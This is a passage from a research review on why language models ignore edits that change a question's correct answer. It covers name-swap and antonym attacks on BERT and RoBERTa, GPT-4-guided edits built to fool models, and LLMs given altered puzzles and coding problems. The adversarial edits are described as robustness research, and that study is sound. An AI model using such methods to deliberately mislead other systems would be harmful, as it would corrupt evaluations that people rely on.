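A much smaller test in the paper's appendix does involve ignored edits. The premise "A white dog running down a path" contradicts the hypothesis "a black dog running down a path". Moving "white" from the dog to the path changes the correct label to neutral, because the premise no longer mentions the dog's colour. Friedman and colleagues made ten edits of this kind by hand, and BERT still predicted contradiction for nine of them. It was right on all 40 control examples, which included the starting pairs and versions that lacked one of the two adjectives.

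BERT's output stayed the same when an edit changed the meaning but kept the opposite adjectives, and it changed when edits removed one of them, as the account based on decisive words predicts. With only ten cases, though, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

A tester who expected BERT to miss changes in word order would have predicted the same nine failures without considering opposites. Moving "white" only reorders the premise's words, whereas the controls that changed the label all dropped an adjective. RoBERTa's insensitivity to alphabetical sorting of hypotheses makes that expectation reasonable. One could distinguish the two explanations by moving an adjective that has no opposite in the other sentence.

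### Edits guided by known shortcuts

If knowing about shortcuts helps predict which edits will fool models, edits that use this knowledge should fool them more often than edits made without it. Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023) made this comparison in *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, using a dataset called ShortcutQA. They had GPT-4 rewrite SQuAD passages to trigger shortcuts known from earlier research, such as by adding a sentence that answered a similar question or removing the question's words from around the answer. In the control condition, GPT-4 extended the passage and rephrased the sentence containing the answer, with no instructions about shortcuts.

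GPT-4 then answered questions about the passages. Its F1 score was 87.4 on the original passages, 79.2 after the unguided edits and 69.8 after the guided ones. The unguided edits lowered the score by 8.2 points, almost half as much as the guided edits, which lowered it by 17.6.

The remaining 9.4 points may not all come from knowledge of shortcuts. At several steps of the guided procedure, GPT-4 wrote more than one version, and the researchers kept whichever most misled an older model, GPT-3.5. They credit both the shortcut instructions and this selection. Applying the same selection to unguided edits would show how much the instructions contributed.

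All the ShortcutQA edits preserve the correct answer, so they test oversensitivity. A matching test of undersensitivity would change the answer while leaving the shortcut in place. For instance, an editor could change the fact the question asks about but keep words from the question near the old answer.

In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) chose where to edit each input by measuring how much each word influenced the model, using integrated gradients and similar methods, instead of working from a general list of shortcuts. Across four models and three datasets, this produced 2.30 times as many verified failures as simpler ways of choosing edits.

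These edits, too, were meant to preserve the answer, but some arguably don't. One example changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", which many readers would no longer call praise. The results suggest that measuring how much a model relies on each word helps to find edits that wrongly change its answer. They don't test the corresponding prediction for undersensitivity, that a model will ignore changes of meaning made through words with low reliance scores.

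### Which SQuAD questions were vulnerable?

Welbl and colleagues searched for name swaps that BERT would ignore and found none for nearly half of the questions. They then compared the questions where the search succeeded with those where it failed. Because they identified the differences after the attacks, their explanations are hypotheses rather than successful predictions.

"What" questions made up 42.1% of the attackable questions but 56.4% of the others. If these figures come from the search that succeeded on 54.7% of questions overall, its success rate was about 47% for "What" questions and 62% for the rest. Welbl and colleagues suggest that "Where", unlike "What", indicates what kind of answer is needed, so the model can pick a place from the passage and ignore the rest of the question.

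This explanation fits the account based on decisive words, but a more precise version should also distinguish among kinds of "What" question. "What city" specifies a type of answer as clearly as "Where" does, so "What city" questions should be as vulnerable as "Where" questions. The reported figures do not separate them from other "What" questions.

The design of the attack might also explain the difference. The attack needs a name to replace, so it would fail on questions without names whatever the model relied on. Attackable questions were also slightly longer (12.3 tokens compared with 11.1), and longer questions may contain more names to swap. Comparing question types with the same number of names would control for this.

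Questions containing the names of countries, cities and similar places were especially vulnerable, while attackable and unattackable questions differed little in most other types of name. Welbl and colleagues point out that word vectors for place names lie close together, which could make the names hard for a model to tell apart. This explanation differs from reliance on a cue, because a model might give the place name plenty of weight and still miss the swap.

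BERT failed on 90.7% of the questions on which RoBERTa failed, well above its overall rate. If both models were attacked on the same set of questions, BERT failed on only about 36% of the rest. RoBERTa's failures therefore predicted BERT's much better than the type of question did.

Both models learned from the same questions, so shared cues could produce this overlap, but so could any property that makes a question easy to attack, such as the number of names or a difficult passage. The overlap was much weaker for individual edits. When the researchers gave BERT the edited questions that had fooled RoBERTa, the attack succeeded again for only 17.5% of them. That figure leaves out cases where BERT kept its answer with a lower probability, but it suggests that predicting which questions are vulnerable is easier than predicting which edits will succeed.

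BERT was also less confident in its original answers to the attackable questions, giving them an average probability of 72.9%, compared with 83.8% for the others. This is surprising because overturning a confident answer takes a larger change in the model's score, so confident answers should survive more edits.

The reversal may arise because the attack counts only swaps that raise the probability of the model's answer, and a probability that is already high has little room to rise. Suppose a model kept its answer after every swap, but the probability of that answer landed at random between 0.7 and 1. A swap would succeed 90% of the time for a question that started at 0.73 but only 3% of the time for one that started at 0.99, even though the model was equally undersensitive on both. Counting every edit that leaves the answer unchanged would show whether low confidence really goes with undersensitivity.

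### A test that could settle the matter

A fair test of these accounts would require researchers to record which edits each one predicts the model will ignore, before they run the model on the edited inputs.

1. Choose the cues and measure how strongly the model relies on each, using one set of examples. This means adding or removing the cue while holding the correct answer fixed, and comparing the effect with that of a similar edit that leaves the cue alone.
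2. Have people write label-changing edits for a separate set of examples, without seeing the model's output. Other people should check that the correct answer really changes.
3. Record which cues each edit keeps, removes or adds, and forecast whether the model will keep its answer.
4. Run the model, and compare the forecasts with those from simpler methods.

For a task with two labels, the measurements could give a forecast like this:

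m′ = m − Σ r꜀ · d꜀.

Here m is the model's margin in favour of its original answer, r꜀ is its measured reliance on cue c, and d꜀ is how far the edit moves that cue against the answer. The model should keep its answer if m′, the margin after the edit, is above zero. If the original margin is 3, removing a cue that contributes 4 to it should change the answer, while editing a feature that contributes 0.5 should not.

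A useful cue measurement would have to predict ignored edits better than two simpler baselines. The first is the model's confidence, which enters the formula through m and might predict many of the ignored edits on its own. The second is embedding distance, meaning how far apart the model's vectors for the original and edited inputs are. This could be predictive because a model may simply miss small changes, as the place names suggest.

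Another baseline is whether the model has memorized the original question. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrote mathematics problems to ask for a different quantity and found that models sometimes still gave the original answer. This seemed to happen more often with older benchmarks, which are more likely to have been in the training data. The pattern was noticed only after the results were in, but someone could use a benchmark's age to predict results on new problems.

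The overlap between BERT and RoBERTa suggests testing several edits of each question. A method that only identifies vulnerable questions will do no better than chance at predicting which of two edits to the same question the model ignores, while a method that identifies the right cue should do well.

The test would also need many examples. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) tried to predict how robust reasoning models' answers would be. One measure reached an AUC of 0.735 at first but only 0.545, close to chance, on an independent set. The study had between 33 and 61 labelled cases, but it would usually have needed 63 to 320 to detect effects of the size it observed.

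Even a successful forecast of this kind would support only the claim that the model relies on the cue. To test gradient starvation or simplicity bias, researchers would have to train several models on data with different numbers of counter-examples, or with cues of different complexity, and forecast which edits each model would ignore before measuring any of them.

### How close recent studies come

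No study of text models appears to have combined all these steps. The nearest equivalent tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked whether the object was there. The correct answer changes from yes to no, so a model that still says yes has missed a label-changing edit. They defined a model's reliance on the scene as its error rate on these questions minus its error rate on questions about unrelated absent objects in the same edited photographs.

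They then used reliance to predict which models would make mistakes on other images, with mixed results. Across 18 models, reliance had a rank correlation of 0.78 with how often a model reported absent objects in unedited photographs that suggested them. Five of six estimates based on the models' own outputs did better, at 0.81 to 0.88, but they required running each model on the test images.

For photographs of objects with misleading handwritten stickers, the researchers instead measured how much each model relied on pasted words. The correlation was 0.93 across nine models they had not used to design the measure, and none of the six output-based estimates exceeded 0.72. On a third test, a model's general tendency to answer yes predicted its errors better than reliance did.

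Mohammad and Younis also preregistered some forecasts. On two collections of new images, choosing a model by its measured reliance and the expected share of misleading questions gave an error rate of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% when they chose the model with the fewest errors on ordinary questions. On a third collection, the predicted improvement did not appear. These results show that reliance measured on some images can predict failures on others. However, this method ranks models and does not predict which individual edits a model will ignore.

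Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) forecast the effects of individual text edits in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*. They deleted one part of a prompt at a time and recorded how much each deletion reduced the chance that a reasoning model would repeat its answer. They trained a copy of the model to predict these effects from the original prompt, reasoning and answer. On new prompts, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.653 for one small model, Qwen3.5-2B. Two much larger language models that read the same material reached 0.522 and 0.417, and a measure based on attention reached 0.016.

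The effects of deletions are therefore partly predictable, even when inspecting attention reveals almost nothing. The study does not measure reliance on particular cues. It also does not separate deletions that should change the answer from those that should not, such as the loss of an irrelevant sentence, which a model is right to ignore. The trained forecaster would be a hard baseline for a cue-based method to beat, though it may need new training for each kind of task. For another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the correlation was between 0.37 and 0.65 on datasets that the forecaster had not trained on.

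Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) show in *Confidence Without Cause* why methods for predicting a model's sensitivity to edits should be compared with simple baselines. They wrote sets of four physics problems that differed only in an irrelevant number, such as the floor area of a laboratory, and used algebra software to prove that the answer stayed the same. In half of 140 sets, changing the number lowered the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the correct answer by a factor of at least 1.65. A classifier that used the model's internal activity predicted which sets had this effect with an AUC of 0.760. A much simpler classifier that used only the model's uncertainty about its next word reached 0.727, and the difference was not statistically clear.

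This study concerns oversensitivity, but it shows the same overlap between models. Llama-3.1-8B was sensitive on 32 of the sets, and Qwen was sensitive on 25 of those (78%), compared with 50% overall. The problems were tightly controlled, so differences in how many words an attack could replace are unlikely to be the only cause of these shared weaknesses.

Other researchers ask whether a model's explanation of its answer helps someone predict its answer to a changed input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a suitable test for reading comprehension, which keeps the passage, replaces the question, and compares predictions made with and without the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations help, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit from the explanations of ordinary models. After the models were trained to explain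 themselves better, their explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. A model's explanation is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how much the model relies on a cue.

Measurements of a model's internal workings may be more dependable. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) checks whether a model processes unfamiliar inputs with the same mechanism as familiar ones, and uses the result to predict whether it will answer them correctly. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of transformers on artificial tasks in which several rules fitted the training data perfectly. Attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule each model would follow on new ones.

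When Li and colleagues disabled the parts of the network behind these patterns, they found that some of those parts had been suppressing the rule that the patterns predicted. A measurement can therefore predict a model's behavior without identifying its cause. The same could be true of a cue that predicts ignored edits, so to establish the cause, researchers need to change the cue or the training and see whether the failures stop.

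## What happens when the suspected cause is removed?

If a suspected cause produces undersensitivity, removing it should make a model respond to changes in meaning that previously didn't affect its output. The result is easiest to interpret when an experiment changes only one thing, but few experiments on text do. For example, adding edited examples to the training data may make a cue unreliable, but it also trains the model on the kind of edit researchers later test.

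### Training on altered questions

Welbl and colleagues tried two ways of making BERT notice swapped names. Both add edited questions to the training data, label them "NoAnswer", and minimize

L(original questions) + λ · L(edited questions),

where L is the cross-entropy loss and λ is 0.25 for SQuAD2.0. In data augmentation, the edits swap names at random. In adversarial training, a small search looks for swaps that currently fool the model. The table also covers NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles.

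| Dataset | Training | Questions attacked successfully | F1, answerable questions | Accuracy, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQuAD2.0** | Ordinary | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0% |
| | Data augmentation | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7% |
| | Adversarial training | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1% |
| **NewsQA** | Ordinary | 37.3% | 53.1 | 61.6% |
| | Data augmentation | 20.8% | 53.6 | 62.1% |
| | Adversarial training | 29.1% | 50.4 | 67.1% |

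Data augmentation cut successful attacks on SQuAD2.0 by about two-thirds, but the model may simply have learned to answer "NoAnswer" more often. Its F1 score on answerable questions fell by 4.9 points and its accuracy on unanswerable ones rose by 4.7, as would happen if it gave that answer more readily to all questions.

A uniform shift towards refusing probably explains only part of the improvement. A successful attack must raise the probability of the model's original answer, so such a shift would usually suppress that answer on the original question before suppressing it on the altered one. Two other results count against this explanation. Adversarial training nearly halved the successful attacks on SQuAD2.0 while lowering F1 on answerable questions by only 0.7. On NewsQA, data augmentation cut successful attacks by 44% and slightly raised both of the other scores.

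The model might instead have learned a new shortcut: refusing whenever the question contains a name that the passage lacks. This shortcut would also work on names that the model had not seen in training swaps, so it could explain why data augmentation lowered the success rate on those names from 51.7% to 20.7%. A better test would swap in another name from the same passage. The Fort Caroline passage also mentions the settlement of St. Augustine, so one could ask what St. Augustine was renamed.

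More frequent refusals or checks for missing names don't easily explain a third result. Welbl and colleagues trained a smaller BERT model on SQuAD1.1 questions whose passages contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single date for a question about a date. The model could therefore find the answer without reading the rest of the question. They then tested it on passages with several candidates. Adding altered questions to the training data raised F1 on this test from 63.1 to 66.6 for people, 58.2 to 65.6 for dates and 48.0 to 58.9 for numbers.

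Every test question had an answer, so refusing more often could only have lowered these scores. The improvement is therefore good evidence that the altered questions made the model use more of each question. But models trained on data without the bias scored between 78.1 and 81.7, so the altered questions recovered only 23% to 34% of the lost performance.

The altered questions also improved BERT Large's performance on a test of oversensitivity. Its F1 score rose from 66.0 to 70.3 on the version of SQuAD to which Jia and Liang added distracting sentences. Making a model more sensitive to one kind of edit therefore does not necessarily make it overreact to another.

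### When a model has no way to decline

A model may keep its old answer because no better one is available. SQuAD1.1 has no "NoAnswer" label, which may help explain why the small search succeeded on 70% of its questions, compared with 34% for SQuAD2.0.

A missing option can hide a change in a model's scores, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model gives "San Mateo" a score of 4 and the only other candidate a score of 1. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives "San Mateo" 95%. Now suppose that swapping Robert Oppenheimer into the question lowers both scores by 3. "San Mateo" still gets 95%, because only the difference between the scores matters. If the model could also choose "NoAnswer", with a fixed score of 3, the same drop in scores would cut the probability of "San Mateo" from 71% to 12% and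 change the model's answer to "NoAnswer".

The lack of a "NoAnswer" option may therefore explain some of the failures on SQuAD1.1, but it can't explain the 34% on SQuAD2.0. It also may not explain the whole difference in failures between the two datasets, because the unanswerable questions in SQuAD2.0 may also teach a model to check details. To separate the two effects, researchers could give a SQuAD1.1 model the "NoAnswer" option but teach it to use that option only for questions about completely unrelated subjects.

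### Training that teaches a model to ignore edits

Some training methods are designed to make a model keep its answer after an edit. One of them, SAFER, randomly replaces words with synonyms throughout training while keeping each example's label. Chen and colleagues compared it with A2T, an ordinary form of adversarial training, and with their own method, Balanced Adversarial Training. The table gives results for RoBERTa on MNLI.

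| Training | Accuracy on ordinary examples | Successful antonym attacks | Successful synonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 87.7% | 55.9% | 30.9% |
| **A2T** | 87.0% | 56.8% | 19.8% |
| **SAFER** | 86.2% | 67.2% | 10.0% |
| **Balanced (triplet version)** | 87.4% | 33.0% | 27.5% |

As with BERT, SAFER made oversensitivity to synonyms much rarer and undersensitivity to antonyms more common.

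Chen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between distance in the model's representation and difference in meaning. SAFER's synonyms are words with nearby vectors, and such words don't always mean the same thing. In one of their examples, "the whole race of human kind" becomes "the whole competition of human kind". Replacing a word with its antonym can also leave a sentence closer to the original than a harmless paraphrase would. A model that learns to give the same answer throughout a region around each sentence may therefore ignore changes of meaning inside that region.

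The balanced method makes a synonym version and an antonym version of each training example. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

max(0, d(x, x_syn) + m − d(x, x_ant)).

Here d is the distance between the model's representations of two inputs. The penalty is zero only when the antonym version is further from the original than the synonym version is, by at least a minimum gap m. Training therefore pulls the synonym version towards the original and pushes the antonym version away.

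A training method can cause undersensitivity without a shortcut in the dataset. The ordinary and SAFER models learned from the same MNLI examples, with the same cues, so the difference in training method explains why the success rate of antonym attacks was 11 percentage points higher against the SAFER model. Cues may still explain some of the 56% of attacks that succeeded against the ordinary model.

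Making models more robust to synonym attacks does not always make them more vulnerable to antonym attacks. A2T reduced successful synonym attacks by about a third and barely changed the success rate of antonym attacks. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negations instead of substituting antonyms, SAFER made models more vulnerable on the Quora questions but had no clear effect on MNLI.

The balanced method trained on antonyms from the same source as the attack, so its success doesn't show whether it helps with other changes of meaning. The attack also assumes that each antonym changes the correct label, which isn't always true. When the label should stay the same, the penalty still pushes the two versions apart, which could teach the model to react to some changes that should not affect its answer.

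### A loss that does not require all the evidence

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss itself. They divide a network's final internal values into the class scores s and the remaining values r. Their network is reversible, so s and r together contain everything in the input x. The information that x provides about the label y is then

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; r | s),

where the last term is what r adds for someone who already knows s. Ordinary training increases only I(y; s). If one cue is enough to predict every training label, the scores can be based on that cue alone. The last term is then zero, even if r contains other evidence that would also identify the label. Nothing in the loss moves that evidence into the scores.

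Their remedy, independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier that is trained to predict the label from r. The main network is trained to make this classifier fail, which removes information about the label from r. Because the network is reversible, that information has to go into the scores. The researchers prove that the scores then keep all the information about the label when a cue disappears. The proof assumes that training succeeds completely, that r does not become more informative after the change, and that the scores and r together do not reveal more than they do separately.

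One test of the method added a single bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a position that gave away the digit. When the pixel was removed from the test images, the reversible network's error rate was 57.1% with ordinary training and 34.7% with the new loss. These errors are overreactions to a missing cue, since the digit stayed the same. A second test measured undersensitivity more directly by changing r while keeping the scores fixed. This could turn an image of one digit into another with ordinary training, but changed only the style of the digit with the new loss.

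Jacobsen and colleagues tested this on images and artificial data, not on text. Their account explains why a network trained with cross-entropy can ignore evidence, but not which evidence it will ignore. Welbl and colleagues kept cross-entropy but changed the data, which removed most of the successful attacks on SQuAD2.0. McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 BERT models were also trained with the same loss, yet they differed greatly in how they handled swaps of subject and object.

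### Penalizing large scores

The theory of gradient starvation suggests a different change to the loss. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues replace weight decay with a penalty on the network's output. For an example with margin m, the loss becomes

log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + (λ / 2) · m².

With λ = 0.1, further confidence now increases the loss once the margin exceeds about 1.6. A strong cue can therefore no longer keep reducing the total loss by making the model more confident on the examples that fit the cue.

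Whether this helps depends on the training data. In the earlier calculation, a cue with value 3 and a second feature with value 1 were both always right. The penalty would stop training at a margin of 1.6, but the cue would still supply nine-tenths of it. Reversing the second feature would lower the margin only to 1.3. The model would be less confident than without the penalty but still undersensitive, keeping its answer with 79% confidence.

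Once the data include counter-examples to the cue, the lowest possible loss requires the same margin on every example, and the two-feature classifier can achieve that only by giving the cue no weight. Puli and colleagues prove a similar result for their artificial data, provided there are more examples than input dimensions. Otherwise, a classifier might equalize the margins by memorizing the exceptions. Language models have enough parameters to memorize many examples, so their result may not extend to these models.

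Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on images and toy data. In one test, networks classified celebrities' hair as blond or dark in photographs, but very few of the blond people in the training data were men. The penalty raised accuracy on the lowest-scoring group from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. In another test, colour was a misleading cue to which digits an image showed. The penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, although the researchers used the test conditions to choose their settings.

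The network with the penalty had still learned to use colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only a misleading colour, its accuracy was 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network's. It did better on normal images because it had also learned the shapes and was less confident about colour. This fits the starvation account, which predicts that weakening the effect of one feature will let the network learn another.

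Puli and colleagues tested related losses on text as well as images, including online comments in which mentions of demographic groups were a shortcut for predicting toxicity. They compared accuracy across groups of comments but did not edit comments to change their labels, so the theory's prediction that these losses reduce undersensitivity to edited text remains untested.

### Editing the training examples by hand

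Counterfactual data gives a more direct test. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowdworkers to edit each example as little as possible so that its label changed. For natural language inference, the workers rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis and left the other unchanged. Other workers checked the new labels. The table gives BERT's accuracy after training on different sets of SNLI examples.

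| Training examples | Ordinary test | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,670 ordinary** | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| **8,300 ordinary** | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| **8,300, including edited versions** | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| **500,000 ordinary** | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Adding the edited versions raised accuracy on edited premises from 39.7% to 64.6%. The fairest comparison is with training on 8,300 ordinary examples, which gave 44.6%, so the edits themselves added about 20 points. Training with the edits also gave higher accuracy on edited premises than training on over 60 times as much ordinary data.

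The edited examples removed a known cue. Each hypothesis now appeared with three premises, each with a different label, so the hypothesis alone no longer predicted the label. A network that saw only hypotheses scored 69.0% on SNLI after ordinary training but 15.4% on the edited premises, because it gave the same answers although the labels had changed. After training only on edited pairs, it did about as well as always choosing the most common label.

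BERT's improvement fits the idea that relying on hypotheses caused many of its errors. But BERT was also trained on edited premises, and that training didn't transfer well to other edits. When trained only on edited premises, it scored 66.3% on edited premises but 50.1% on edited hypotheses, below the 59.5% it scored on edited hypotheses after training on half as many ordinary examples.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, sorted counterfactual edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI examples plus an edited version of each, using one type of edit per model, and compared each model with one trained on 1,400 unedited examples.

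| Training data | Test: inserted words | Test: replaced words | Test: changed quantities | Test: changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary examples** | 74.9% | 75.2% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| **Edits that insert words** | 79.3% | 67.8% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| **Edits that replace words** | 68.6% | 79.7% | 69.9% | 66.0% |

Training on each type of edit improved the model on that type and made it worse on the others in the table. Joshi and He explain this with a premise about two children eating a pizza. If an edit changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis and reverses the label, every other word appears with both labels. A simple model would then rely only on the verb and miss a change from "two children" to "three children".

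They also analyse a simplified linear model in which several features determine the label but the edits change only some of them. The unedited features then look as unreliable as an irrelevant cue, so the model gives them too little weight. If, by one measure, the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal, the edited data can do more harm than good.

These results help test whether anyone can predict which changes a model will miss. The researchers chose which type of edit to include in training, and the model got worse at the types they left out, as their analysis had suggested. However, the table reports accuracy rather than how often the model's answer stayed the same, so some of the errors may be new wrong answers.

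Handmade edits can also introduce or strengthen cues. In Kaushik and colleagues' edited inference data, hypotheses with a negation were even more likely to be contradictions than in the original examples. On MNLI examples where a negation did not signal contradiction, RoBERTa scored 63.3% after ordinary training and 55.7% after training on the edited data.

### Does debiasing make models rely less on cues?

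Debiasing methods try to reduce reliance on a cue without collecting new labels. One of them, product of experts, combines the main model's predictions with those of a weaker model that relies on the cue. When the weaker model gets an example right, the combined loss is small, so the main model learns little from that example. The same mechanism causes gradient starvation, but here it keeps the main model from learning the cue.

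Researchers often test such methods on HANS. In *UNMASK*, product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 9.5% to 54.3% on examples where shared words wrongly suggest entailment. The standard deviation between runs was 19 points. Accuracy was still only 15.3% when the hypothesis was a string of consecutive words from the premise.

The overall scores imply that the model's accuracy on true entailments fell only from about 99% to 95%, so it was not just predicting "not entailment" more often. Changing the data can also help. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports that debiased training data raised BERT's overall HANS accuracy from 54.4% to as much as 67.7%.

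HANS comes close to testing label-changing edits, but it does not take an example that the model got right, edit it, and check whether the model's answer changes. Many other evaluations are even less direct and only measure how well a debiased model does on another dataset.

Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) show in *Think Twice* why better transfer is weak evidence that a model relies less on a shortcut. They split SQuAD questions into two groups by a cue, such as whether the answer was close to words from the question, and measured how much better a model did on one group than on the other. To avoid counting random differences, they used the gap between the two groups' confidence intervals rather than between their averages.

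One debiasing method, confidence regularization, trains a model to be less certain on examples where a biased model does well. When the researchers used it against the word-distance cue, BERT's average F1 score on three other datasets rose by 2.8 points, but the gap between the two groups of SQuAD questions grew by 1.1 points. Another method, LearnedMixin, reduced these gaps the most on average but lowered scores on the other datasets by an average of 5.3 points.

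The gap is an imperfect measure of reliance, because one group of questions may be harder than the other. To estimate this difference in difficulty, Mikula and colleagues calculated the same gaps for people who had answered the questions. People had a large gap for only one of the cues studied, answer length, and most models had a similar gap for that cue.

Shared cues probably explain why transfer and reliance can rise together. Every cue the researchers detected in the SQuAD model also affected a model trained on at least one other dataset. The model trained on TriviaQA had larger gaps than the SQuAD model on all of these cues. AdversarialQA consists of questions that people wrote to fool a SQuAD model. Only the model trained on it had smaller gaps than the SQuAD model on every cue where the SQuAD model's gap exceeded people's.

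## Do the accounts carry over to large language models?

In almost all of these experiments, researchers fine-tuned a model on one task, with a fixed set of labels and training data that anyone could inspect. By contrast, a company today trains one large language model on a vast amount of text, and users then give it tasks by writing prompts.

A prompted model can reply in any form. It might repeat the old answer, give a new one, ask what the user meant, or repeat the old answer while remarking that the question looks odd. Researchers therefore have to decide which replies count as unchanged. They also usually can't count how often a suspected cue appeared with each answer in training, as they could for "nobody" in SNLI, because most companies don't publish their training data.

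The suspected cue is often a whole familiar problem rather than a single word. A famous riddle appears on many web pages, nearly always with the same answer, so a model could recognize the riddle from its opening and give that answer even if the rest has been changed. This is still a shortcut, but a person who notices a small change in a well-known problem might also take it for a typo and answer the question the writer probably meant.

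### Programming problems with one word reversed

The finding that only 54% of solutions changed after a reversed quantifier comes from a July 2025 experiment by Ismailov and Asanova, who used 50 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. They edited each problem up to ten times in succession. In one version, each edit swapped a key word, such as "max" for "min". In another, each edit replaced an ordinary word with an obscure technical one, and in a third, each edit deleted another 10% of the words. The models wrote code for each edited problem, and the researchers ran it on the original problem's tests. They counted code that still passed as a reuse of the old solution.

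The researchers suspected that models recognized a problem by the name of the requested function, so they also tried replacing that name with the neutral word "solved". The table gives the share of solutions that passed the original tests.

| Edit | Function name kept | Function name masked |
|---|---|---|
| **Key word reversed** | 46% | 34% |
| **Technical term inserted** | 56% | 46% |
| **Words deleted** | 85% | 65% |

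The function's name clearly matters, but the drop from 46% to 34% has more than one explanation. If the text asks for a minimum and the name still begins with "max", the prompt contradicts itself, and following the name is defensible. Masking the name removes the contradiction. Masking also lowered the pass rate when the only edit was to delete words, which suggests some of the code got worse. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since Ismailov and Asanova report that the step-by-step results with and without the name differed by only 3 to 6 points.

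Passing the original tests is an imperfect sign that a model ignored an edit. A later swap can undo an earlier one, for example by turning "min" back into "max". The researchers stopped a run when an edit recreated an earlier description, but two swaps could still cancel out in meaning while leaving different wording. They acknowledge that some altered problems may have been compatible with the original tests. Code can also fail those tests because of a bug rather than because the model followed the edit, and the models failed about 8% to 15% of the unedited problems. The 54% therefore doesn't mean that the models solved 54% of the new problems. It comes from only three models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the researchers ran the three reasoning models only with the name masked.

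The technical terms are harder still to interpret. One problem asked for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". The edits eventually changed "characters" to "morphemes" (units of meaning, such as "un-" and "happy"). All six models still split the text at spaces, but "non-space morphemes" makes little sense, so that may be the best interpretation.

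### Familiar puzzles with a changed condition

Puzzles allow a cleaner test because the person who alters one can also work out its new answer. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, April 2025) presents 158 pairs of short Chinese text problems, mostly at elementary-school level. The second problem in each pair looks almost the same as the first but needs a different method. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and the question still asks how many hours they will take to meet, so the correct answer is that they never will.

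Across more than 20 models, the average score was 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. To check whether the models were correcting what looked like typing mistakes, Yan and colleagues added an instruction that the problem was correct and should be taken literally. In a further test, they also showed the model the original problem with its solution.

| Model | Original problems | Altered problems | Altered, told to read literally | Altered, also shown the original |
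|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI o1** | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 | 49.4 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 | 41.3 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 | 29.0 |

Some of o1's errors seem to come from assuming a typing mistake, since its score rose by almost 20 points when it had both the instruction and the original problem for comparison. That assumption explains much less for DeepSeek-R1, which gained six points. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9 to 44.4, and the researchers noticed that models often became too strict, for example by questioning what "fair" meant when asked whether a game was fair.

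The altered set includes 32 problems with no solution, and none of the nine models analyzed more closely scored above 15% on these. When GPT-4.5 had the literal-reading instruction and an example of another unsolvable problem, its score rose from 13% to 58%. GPT-4.5 may therefore have made many of its errors because it treated every question as answerable, much like a SQuAD1.1 model with no "NoAnswer" option. DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 3% to 11% with the same instruction and example.

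These scores count every kind of wrong answer, so they don't give the rate at which models repeated the old answer. The researchers also chose original problems that models could already solve well, which makes the fall in scores look larger than it would for randomly chosen puzzles.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, October 2025) describes a similar test with 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. It reports that leading models solved nearly all of the originals, but on the altered versions OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The researchers attribute many of the errors to memorized solutions that no longer fit.

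Some of their edited puzzles have debatable answers. In a familiar riddle, a dog crosses a river without getting wet because the river is frozen. The altered version is set on a hot day with heavy rain, and the dog crosses "without getting a single fur wet". The intended answer appears to be that the dog is bald. A model's answer that the river is frozen does not account for the hot day, but a person could easily fail to think of a bald dog. The researchers rewrote 43 of the more open-ended puzzles to narrow the possible answers, in this case by asking whether a frozen river or a bald dog was more likely.

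Deleting the question gives weaker evidence of memorization. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) removed the final sentence from school mathematics problems, and models still gave the expected answer 20% to 40% of the time. One problem says that Josh bought a house for $80,000, spent $50,000 on repairs and raised its value by 150%. A model could answer from memory, but it could also infer that the missing question is about profit, as many readers would.

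### Measuring memory before measuring failure

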